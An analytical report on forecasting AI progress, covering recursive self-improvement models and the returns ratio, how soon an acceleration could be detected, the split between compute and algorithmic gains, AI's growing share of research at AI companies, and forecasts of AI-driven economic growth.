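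1. Epoch AI estimated 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, using data up to December 2025. The pace rose by a factor of 1.87.
2. The midpoints of the two periods are about 23 points apart. At 5 points per doubling, that is 4.6 doublings of the time horizon.
3. If the growth rate rose smoothly with the horizon, ε is log₂(1.87)/4.6, or about 0.2.
4. At the midpoint of the later period, in February 2025, the horizon was growing at a continuous rate of 2.15 a year. The curve therefore reaches infinity after 1/(0.2 × 2.15), or 2.3 years, in mid-2027.
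5. On the way there, the ECI should have risen by about 24 points between December 2025 and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A constant pace implies 11 points.

The record rose by 11 or 12 points, depending on which of Epoch AI's scores we use for GPT-6 Astra. This fits a one-time rise well and is strong evidence against feedback of that strength, but only weak evidence against milder feedback. The low end of Epoch AI's interval for the change of pace is a factor of 1.3, which gives an ε of about 0.08 and a predicted gain of 14 points. We can't distinguish that from 11 with nine months of data. Smoothly steepening curves also did nearly as well as the best of the eight curves Epoch AI compared.

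More importantly, people did most AI research during these years, so a feedback loop that starts only when AI takes over the research would barely show up in the data so far.

### The returns ratio

To forecast such a loop, researchers need a model of how research effort produces progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use one from the economics of innovation. In the notation of Li and colleagues, it is

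dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when labour increases, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software means more effective labour, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

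The returns ratio r is λ/β, so ε equals β × (r − 1). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data before full automation. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubles every year and research effort doubles every 1.4 years, r is 1.4. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison, using the number of human researchers to represent effort, and concluded that r was probably above 1.

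The uncertainty is large. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper by Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for three areas of AI range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Li and colleagues quote one estimate's 90% interval as 0.727 to 2.094. The table shows what this means if β is 1.01 and AI software initially doubles every 4.5 months:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time until infinity |
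|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 121% | Never |
| 1 | 100% | Never |
| 1.386 (central estimate) | 76% | 17 months |
| 2.094 | 46% | 6 months |

Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the interval as an illustration. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time until infinity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite, because values of r just above 1 imply extremely long waits. A forecaster who uses this model should therefore report a median and a range.

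Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the measures of research effort used in such estimates are flawed. For example, counting the papers in one field misses ideas that its researchers borrowed from other fields. If total effort grew faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r will be too high.

The central estimate of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas one would expect less than a doubling because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. An estimate of r alone can't provide a date for when the curve reaches infinity. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same, but ε would be halved and the curve would take twice as long to reach infinity.

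The value of r can also change. Chan and colleagues regard infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and they expect physical limits to push r below 1 eventually. The practical question is how many doublings happen before r falls below 1.

A value below 1 for software alone may not rule out an explosion either. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also model feedback between research sectors and a loop in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, fully automated software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Testing that forecast requires data on the whole economy, not just on AI models.

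### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could distinguish AI progress from steady exponential growth if AI took over all the research and the true value of r were 1.386.

In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves capability by the same fraction h, where 0.01 is a 1% improvement and 1 is a doubling. Better AI then finds the next idea sooner on average. The rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate per idea is

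ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

With an ε of 0.39, a doubling gives an ℓ of 0.27, so ideas arrive 31% more often after each one.

The observer has unusually good information. They see every idea, know the initial arrival rate, and know what ℓ would be if progress were accelerating. After n waiting times, they decide once between a constant rate and an accelerating one. To keep the chance of each kind of error at 5%, they need about

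n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

ideas when ℓ is small. The exponent comes from how evidence builds up:

1. After k ideas, the two explanations disagree about the logarithm of the arrival rate by k × ℓ.
2. The next waiting time is a noisy measurement of that rate and contributes evidence in proportion to (k × ℓ)².
3. Over n ideas, the evidence adds up to about ℓ² × n³/3. This is the squared distance between the two explanations, in standard deviations.
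4. With a cut-off halfway between them, error rates of 5% require a distance of 2 × 1.645, or 3.29.
5. Setting ℓ² × n³/3 equal to 3.29² and solving for n gives the formula.

For larger ideas the formula is too optimistic, so Li and colleagues also computed the exact numbers:

| Improvement per idea | Ideas needed, by formula | Ideas needed, exact | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left |
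|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (60%) |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (33%) |
| Doubling | 7.6 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (9%) |
| Tenfold | 3.4 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (1%) |

Each percentage is the expected time left as a share of the expected total. When each idea doubles capability, the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 19.0 months, and the first nine take 17.3. By the time the observer can tell that progress is accelerating, capability has grown 512-fold and the pace is 11 times its starting value.

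The size of a typical idea therefore matters a great deal, but Li and colleagues say it has no direct counterpart in real data. Company researchers who log every small improvement may be close to the first row of the table. Outsiders who see only major model releases, each combining many improvements, are probably closer to the third.

A real observer with the same record would do worse, because they wouldn't know the initial arrival rate. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but don't prove, that estimating this rate would require 1.59 times as many ideas. Nine doublings would become about 14, leaving around two weeks. If ℓ is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough for every value, because a small enough ℓ looks the same as steady growth. The observer also has to work out when the acceleration began, and checking repeatedly adds false alarms.

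Even an observer who knew all the parameters couldn't predict the date precisely. With doubling-sized ideas, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. At the start, when the doubling time is 4.5 months, that range is 10 to 32 months. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In this example, the doubling time is already shorter than that when full automation begins, so starting then would be too late.

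### Evidence from inside the loop

This detection limit applies only to tests that rely on the timing of ideas. Evidence about the steps in the feedback loop could reveal it much earlier, just as birth rates were a better guide to future population than population size was.

The first link is how much research labour AI provides. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, recommends requiring companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their AI is progressing and how they allocate research spending. Activity figures alone would not be enough, because an agent can run all day and contribute very little. OpenAI measured 3.1 days of agent work per human workday in August 2026, but Li and colleagues point out that this is not an estimate of effective labour.

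The second link is how much progress the extra labour produces. Ho and Whitfill conclude that targeted experiments are the best way to measure this. A company could, for example, give several comparable teams the same computing budget but different numbers of AI agents, and measure how much each team improves a model. That would provide direct evidence about λ. Repeating the experiment with later models could show whether improvements are getting harder to find.

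Such experiments would also help separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more computing power. The historical record can't easily do this when a company adds both at the same time. But a small experiment might exaggerate the returns to labour if the most important ideas can only be tested with very large training runs.

### Why a delay removes the infinity

Companies have to train, test and deploy a new AI model before an improvement can strengthen the AI workforce, but the basic model assumes this happens immediately. 董 reports that a single training run for a frontier model can take more than three months.

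Li and colleagues added a fixed delay D, so that today's research labour depends on the software of D months ago. Capability then stays finite at every date, however large r is. During the next D months, the only AI systems doing research are ones whose software already exists, so they provide a finite amount of labour and make a finite amount of progress. The same is true of each later period of D months.

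Growth can still be so fast that preparing for it would be hardly easier than preparing for infinite growth. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI system that had reached 1,000 times its starting capability would reach about a million times 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

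The result depends on the delay staying fixed. Ord finds that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. A forecaster who predicts such a date therefore has to explain how training, testing and deployment could shrink from months to days and then to minutes. Companies can measure the generation time directly, and outsiders can partly track it from reported training times. If it stops shrinking, growth may still be faster than exponential, but the forecast of a finite date fails.

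## Finding out whether scaling or AI research caused a break

The ECI's pace nearly doubled in 2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. We can't tell from either figure what caused the speed-up or whether it will last. Over those years AI companies trained models with more computing power, hired more researchers, let models work longer on each answer and gave AI agents more of the research.

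An analyst can narrow down the causes in four steps:

1. List the inputs to AI progress and find out how fast each one grew before and after the break.
2. Set aside any input that kept growing at the same rate, unless there is evidence that its effect changed.
3. Estimate how much of the extra progress each remaining input can explain.
4. Write down what each explanation predicts, then check the predictions against later data.

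An input that grows fivefold every year can drive a steady trend, but it can't by itself make the trend steeper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect these estimates of growth:

| Input | Estimated growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, with little data after 2024 |
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold a year |
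| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Spending on training data | Almost no estimates |

OpenAI's surge in AI coding came far too late to explain a break in 2024, but it could help explain one in 2026.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

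AI researchers call computing power "compute". Ho and colleagues separate its contribution from that of better algorithms with the formula

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability on the paper's original scale, and F is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The slope k is the gain in capability when ln(F) rises by 1, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms.

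Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all models would credit compute with some of the algorithms' gains. Ho and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. They take three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data but differ in compute, so the slope within a family is an estimate of k. The average is 0.168.
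2. For other models, they calculate b as C − k × ln(F).
3. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year.
4. If C stays fixed while b rises by 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Each year, developers therefore need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because the compute used to train a distilled model is only part of what produced it.

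One unit of C corresponds to about 24 ECI points, so doubling the training compute adds about 2.8 points. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year adds about 6 points a year, and better algorithms add about 7. The total of 13 is close to the 14 points a year that the ECI has actually gained.

The split depends heavily on k. Suppose C rises by 0.55 a year in total and compute grows 4.5-fold, which raises ln(F) by 1.50. Compute then contributes 1.50 × k, and algorithms get credit for the rest:

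| Estimate of k | From compute | From algorithms | Compute's share | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% | 3.5-fold |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 46% | 6-fold |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% | 22-fold |

These are close to the 4-, 6- and 20-fold figures in the paper. A lower k raises the figures in the last column because more of the progress is attributed to algorithms and because a developer would need more compute to match each unit of that progress. Statistical error widens the range further, to between 1 and 50, where a factor of 1 would mean that algorithms had not improved.

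Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to drop it. Cunningham and colleagues cite other studies that estimate yearly gains of 3-fold for the first stage of training and 3.5- to 10-fold for the whole process. The sixfold estimate is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise split than "about half compute, about half algorithms".

The label "algorithms" is also too narrow for b, which includes everything except training compute. b goes up if a company buys better data, runs its models for longer on each question, or tunes them to popular benchmarks.

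### What changed in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, it contributed about 6 points a year in both periods. Everything else then contributed about 2 points a year before the break and more than 9 after it.

Training compute would have had to grow about 27-fold a year after the break to explain the whole change. Data on recent training runs are sparse, but companies could hardly have kept that up for two years while the world's chip capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. So the cause is probably something the formula counts in b.

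The three obvious candidates are reasoning models, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, and developers began to use it much more heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also increased inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Epoch AI notes that these changes were closely connected and happened within a few months of each other. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and longer reasoning takes more inference compute, so we can't easily separate their effects.

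The timing is slight evidence against reasoning models having caused the break, because the first one came out just after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the ECI's break. But the argument for an earlier cause depends on very few models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not use this kind of reasoning, scored 130 in June 2024, when the old trend predicted about 129. That difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's analysis also dated one of the other early models four months too early.

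AI-driven research is a poor explanation for the 2024 change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In one influential experiment, AI slowed them down.

The ECI's gap above its old trend grew from about 12 points in August 2025 to about 20 in September 2026. If reasoning had added only a one-time, fixed number of points, the gap would have stayed constant after the initial jump. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models improved faster than other models after their initial jump.

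A temporary boost can still last a year or more. Suppose reinforcement learning started with 1% as much compute as the rest of training, and developers increased it tenfold every six months. Reinforcement learning compute would match the rest in a year if the rest stayed constant, or in about 18 months if the rest grew 4.5-fold a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total budget. The ECI would rise faster until then and more slowly afterward, even though developers had not run out of compute or ideas.

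Inference spending could produce a similar pattern. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues derive from older studies imply that using about 16% to 35% more inference compute raises performance by as much as one ECI point. To add 7 extra points a year, developers would have to increase the compute used for each answer about three- to eightfold every year. They could do that for a while, but after two years each answer would use between 8 and 67 times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are out of date and combine studies with different tasks, so they show only that inference spending could have had an effect of about the right size.

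The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen later | A direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning was a one-time gain | A jump, then about 8 points a year again | Test the same models with reasoning switched off |
| Developers increased inference spending | Progress slows when the compute per answer stops rising | Give old and new models the same inference budget |
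| Reinforcement learning grew from a small base | Progress slows once it uses much of the training budget | Compare tasks that computers can check with tasks that need human judgement |
| AI took over more of the research | Progress speeds up further as AI improves | Measure improvements in algorithms at fixed training compute |

The record so far is evidence against the simplest version of a one-time gain. It is consistent with a boost from reinforcement learning, inference spending or both, and we can't tell from two years of steady progress whether that boost is about to end.

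### How far scaling can carry the trend

People often cite scaling laws as evidence that more compute will keep AI improving. In the formula C = k × ln(F) + b, capability has no maximum because the logarithm never stops rising. But a constant yearly gain requires compute to multiply by the same factor every year. With Ho and colleagues' average k, compute contributes:

| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI points a year from compute |
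|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 6.0 |
| 3.3-fold | 4.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6 |
| None | 0 |

A limit on compute growth would therefore slow progress, but it would cap capability only if compute stopped growing altogether and algorithms also stopped improving.

The best-known scaling laws forecast only how well a model predicts the next word of a text, not its broader capabilities. Prediction error has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, but that floor doesn't limit how well a model can write software or prove theorems. Companies have published very little about how reinforcement learning scales, so outsiders can't say much about how long its gains will last.

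Slower growth in compute could also slow the progress of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many recent improvements in algorithms work much better in large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With an A of 50 and a T of 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability, but doubling it again to 200 adds nothing until T also rises. If AI progress works even partly like this, calculating the effect of a compute slowdown from k alone would make it look too small. Developers may, however, have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because they expected to have more compute. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

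Training compute has grown faster than the world's chip capacity, which is possible only while the largest training runs take a growing share of the chips. This can continue for a while, because in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. If its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year and its final runs 4.5-fold, the final runs would use up the whole budget after about seven years and would constrain experiments long before that.

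Money could run out sooner. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, increasing capacity 3.3-fold each year requires spending 2.3 times as much each year. Spending that started at 1% of world output would then exceed world output within six years. Leading AI companies' revenue has kept up so far, growing 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 by Todd's count. But the price of compute rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, which suggests that demand was already growing faster than supply.

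Limits on electricity and building sites are harder to express as a yearly growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. On data, some researchers think better algorithms will let models learn more from what they have, while others think most of the progress credited to algorithms has come from better data. Filtering the text used in the first stage of training probably gives a one-time gain, but companies can keep making new exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI's help.

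The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks shortages of energy and chips are unlikely to stall progress, because there is no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since a trend can look steady until shortly before it stops, as growth in processor clock speeds did. Tracking chip orders, power connections and financing is better because it can reveal a shortage before any capability score is affected.

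### Whether AI is already speeding up AI progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so we need evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published some evidence of this kind. It searched Slack messages and other internal records to estimate AI's role in its research and engineering, and rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

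Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that no part of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, and that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

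These figures are good evidence that AI does much more of the work than it did in early 2026, but progress has sped up far less. Anthropic said publicly in August that, in its assessment, AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. The best public ECI score rose by 16 or 17 points in the year to September 2026, compared with about 13 the year before. The difference between the two gains is within the margin of error, whereas a 1.9-fold speed-up would have produced a gain of about 25 points.

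The ECI and METR's estimate for Anthropic can both be right, because a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by catching up. For example, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare the model with other companies' models, and on that scale it was about on trend.

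Todd considers four explanations for Mythos. It might be a fluke or catching up, Anthropic might have made an unusually large training run, AI might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He finds a fluke or a large training run most plausible. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would add about 6 ECI points, as much as compute normally contributes in a year. Anthropic couldn't repeat such a jump every few months.

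To estimate AI's share of a speed-up, an analyst has to convert gains in researchers' productivity into faster progress. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute. This suggests the rule of thumb

speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^0.39

A fourfold gain then speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which fits Anthropic's estimate of a less than twofold effect. Doubling the pace takes roughly a sixfold gain. The exponent is also close to one-third, the share of model-training costs that went to researchers' salaries in a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending should roughly match its effect on output.

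The rule gives a way to check METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. If the estimate is right, AI alone sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which would require researchers to be about four times as productive. Researchers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview in spring 2026. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true gain was about 1.6-fold, which would make AI responsible for only about a fifth of the speed-up. Productivity has probably risen since then, so 80% is possible, but AI's share depends almost entirely on the productivity gain, which nobody has measured well.

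Surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI has raised researchers' productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its surveys, question more people and offer more detailed answer choices. In an earlier METR experiment, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Counting lines of code isn't much better. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that had made the company's researchers eight times as productive, the rule of thumb would imply a 2.2-fold speed-up, more than METR found from all causes together.

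### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law explains much of the gap. If AI does a share s of a project's work m times as fast as people did, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/m)

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the remaining work takes as long as before.

| Share of work AI does | If AI is 10 times as fast | If AI takes no time at all |
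|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

At Anthropic, Claude already writes so much code that reviewing it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Running experiments can also be a bottleneck, because agents can easily propose more than the company has chips to run.

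The table also shows why an effect that is small today may not stay small. Going from 90% to 99% can have a very large effect, even though going from 26% to 50% has little. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

AI may also speed up only the parts of research with little left to gain. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model. Making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of the original, and perfecting it cuts the total to 50%. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until somebody improved the other process.

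A steady trend can't rule out that AI is already making a large contribution to progress, because new ideas get harder to find and AI might only be offsetting that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort has roughly tripled each year while algorithms improved at a steady pace. Suppose a company stops hiring and AI agents provide all further growth in research effort. The ECI would stay on its old trend line, but without the agents it would have fallen below that line.

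### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or compute. Their threshold for this is easiest to understand in ECI points:

1. Better algorithms currently add about 7 points a year, while research effort triples.
2. If staff and compute stopped growing, AI would have to provide that tripling to keep algorithms improving at the same pace.
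3. A gain of 7 points in capability would therefore have to triple research effort, which is about 15% per point (the natural logarithm of 3, divided by 7.1).

If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates. The threshold depends less on k than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues use a higher k than Ho and colleagues but assume that algorithms improve more slowly, 3-fold a year instead of 6-fold. Both pairs of numbers imply that algorithms add about 7 points a year.

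To estimate how strong the feedback actually was, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and brought no clear productivity gain, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Even if researchers had become four times as productive over that period, the gain would be only about 9% per point. With Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold increase, it would be 3%. Either way, the feedback was too weak on average to sustain an acceleration.

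An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, though. Anthropic's researchers reported a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview about two months later. If those models were 7 points apart, the gain was 10% per point, but if they were only 4 points apart, it was 17%, which is above the threshold. These survey answers are too unreliable to show that the feedback has become strong enough, but they are a good reason to measure it again with each new model.

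In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

More data on automation may not settle the dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that experts who disagree about acceleration also hold different assumptions about how AI research works. If the share of work that Claude leads rose from 26% to 60%, someone who expects an acceleration would take the rise as a sign that it was close, while someone who considers compute the bottleneck would expect more work to be held up waiting for compute.

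Companies could help by publishing how fast their algorithms improve at a fixed amount of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they could make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If extra researchers would help only with extra compute, compute is the bottleneck, and automating more of the researchers' work will do little until companies have more chips.

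## Testing forecasts that AI will speed up economic growth and medicine

Forecasts about the economy and medicine need to be tested against their own historical trends, and the economic trend is unusually steady. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate, it doubles every 35 years. Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2024) plots income per person from 1880 onwards on a logarithmic axis, and the result is close to a straight line.

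### Why earlier technologies did not bend the trend

Electricity, cars and computers all spread during those 150 years without visibly changing the long-run growth rate. One reason may be that new technologies spread slowly, and a gain that arrives over half a century adds little to growth in any one year. Rinehart (2026) notes in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that factories only finished switching to electric power in the 1940s.

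New ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. Without new technologies, growth might have fallen below 2%.

Jones emphasises a third reason, which he calls weak links. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. As in Amdahl's law, the overall gain is limited by the steps that faster chips don't speed up.

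A technology can therefore matter a great deal without changing the growth trend. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how productive US businesses would have been if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but existing machines had kept improving. They find that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it, would have grown 87% less by 2023. This figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over. It falls to 57% if tasks are harder to substitute for one another, but even then automation provided most of the growth, and the trend stayed straight.

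This makes 2% a hard baseline to beat. AI could replace computers as the main source of productivity growth and still only continue the old trend.

### From a tenth of a point to 30% a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts from 2024 for the following decade, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They also model two scenarios of their own. In the first, AI continues the past trend of automation, and in the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the second scenario is too slow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments for growth above 30% a year.

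| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds 0.7 points a year to TFP growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | Income per person grows by 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, economy automates like computing | Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040 |
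| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of widespread automation and growth above 30% a year by 2100 |

These forecasts concern different series (TFP, income per person and total output), so one could come true while another failed. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold requires world output, as statistical agencies measure it, to exceed its highest previous value by 30% within a year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They also cite Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate of a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

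### The case for explosive growth

The best argument for explosive growth is that AI would turn labour into something investors can buy more of. Today a country can double its machines within a few decades, but it can't double its workers by spending money. If AI could do all the work, the feedback would run as follows:

1. Suppose the economy doubles its capital, which now includes its AI workers. With unchanged technology, output is multiplied by 2^b. If a second identical set of factories and workers would produce as much as the first, b is 1.
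2. Doubling research spending eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r, where r is the returns ratio.
3. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(b + r). If b + r is above 1, output more than doubles, and the extra output pays for further growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r in the US economy, which is too low for research alone to drive an explosion. Here, though, an explosion only requires b to be above 0.68. If b is 1, doubling all the inputs makes output 2.5 times as large.

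They also show that growth could pass 30% a year without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker, based on the computing power of a human brain and 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, growth in their model exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, as many countries have done. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, which is within the range they consider, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the cost would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years. But the calculation leaves out robots, and a boom in demand could raise chip prices.

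### How much the remaining human tasks hold growth back

The main argument against explosive growth is that some essential tasks, called weak links, will still need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to these tasks, and the numbers support that conclusion.

How tightly they bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, a shortage of one task can't be made up at all. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 between tasks. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

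(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so producing it at no cost would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work as a whole is a third of the economy by one estimate, and doing all of it at no cost would raise output by less than 20%.

Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation and get a 100-fold increase. They assume that AI takes over 90% of tasks and that σ is 0.5, but the most important difference is easy to miss. They let the workers and equipment that AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti hold the remaining tasks fixed in this example. The table puts both assumptions side by side:

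| Share of tasks AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 20-fold | 400-fold |

The truth is probably in between, because a former accountant can learn to care for elderly patients, but an office building can't do that work. Annual growth also depends on how long the increase takes. A 100-fold increase means growth of 58% a year if it takes 10 years, and 17% if it takes 30. A 10-fold increase over 10 years means 26% a year, just short of the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and that AI could not be infinitely productive. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could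 have run at most 100 million human-level AI workers.

Governments could also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries that restricted AI would give up enormous wealth and military power. They note that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the bans were repealed in the 1840s. England was trying to keep technology from rivals, though, and a government has more control over how AI is used in its own hospitals, courts and power grid.

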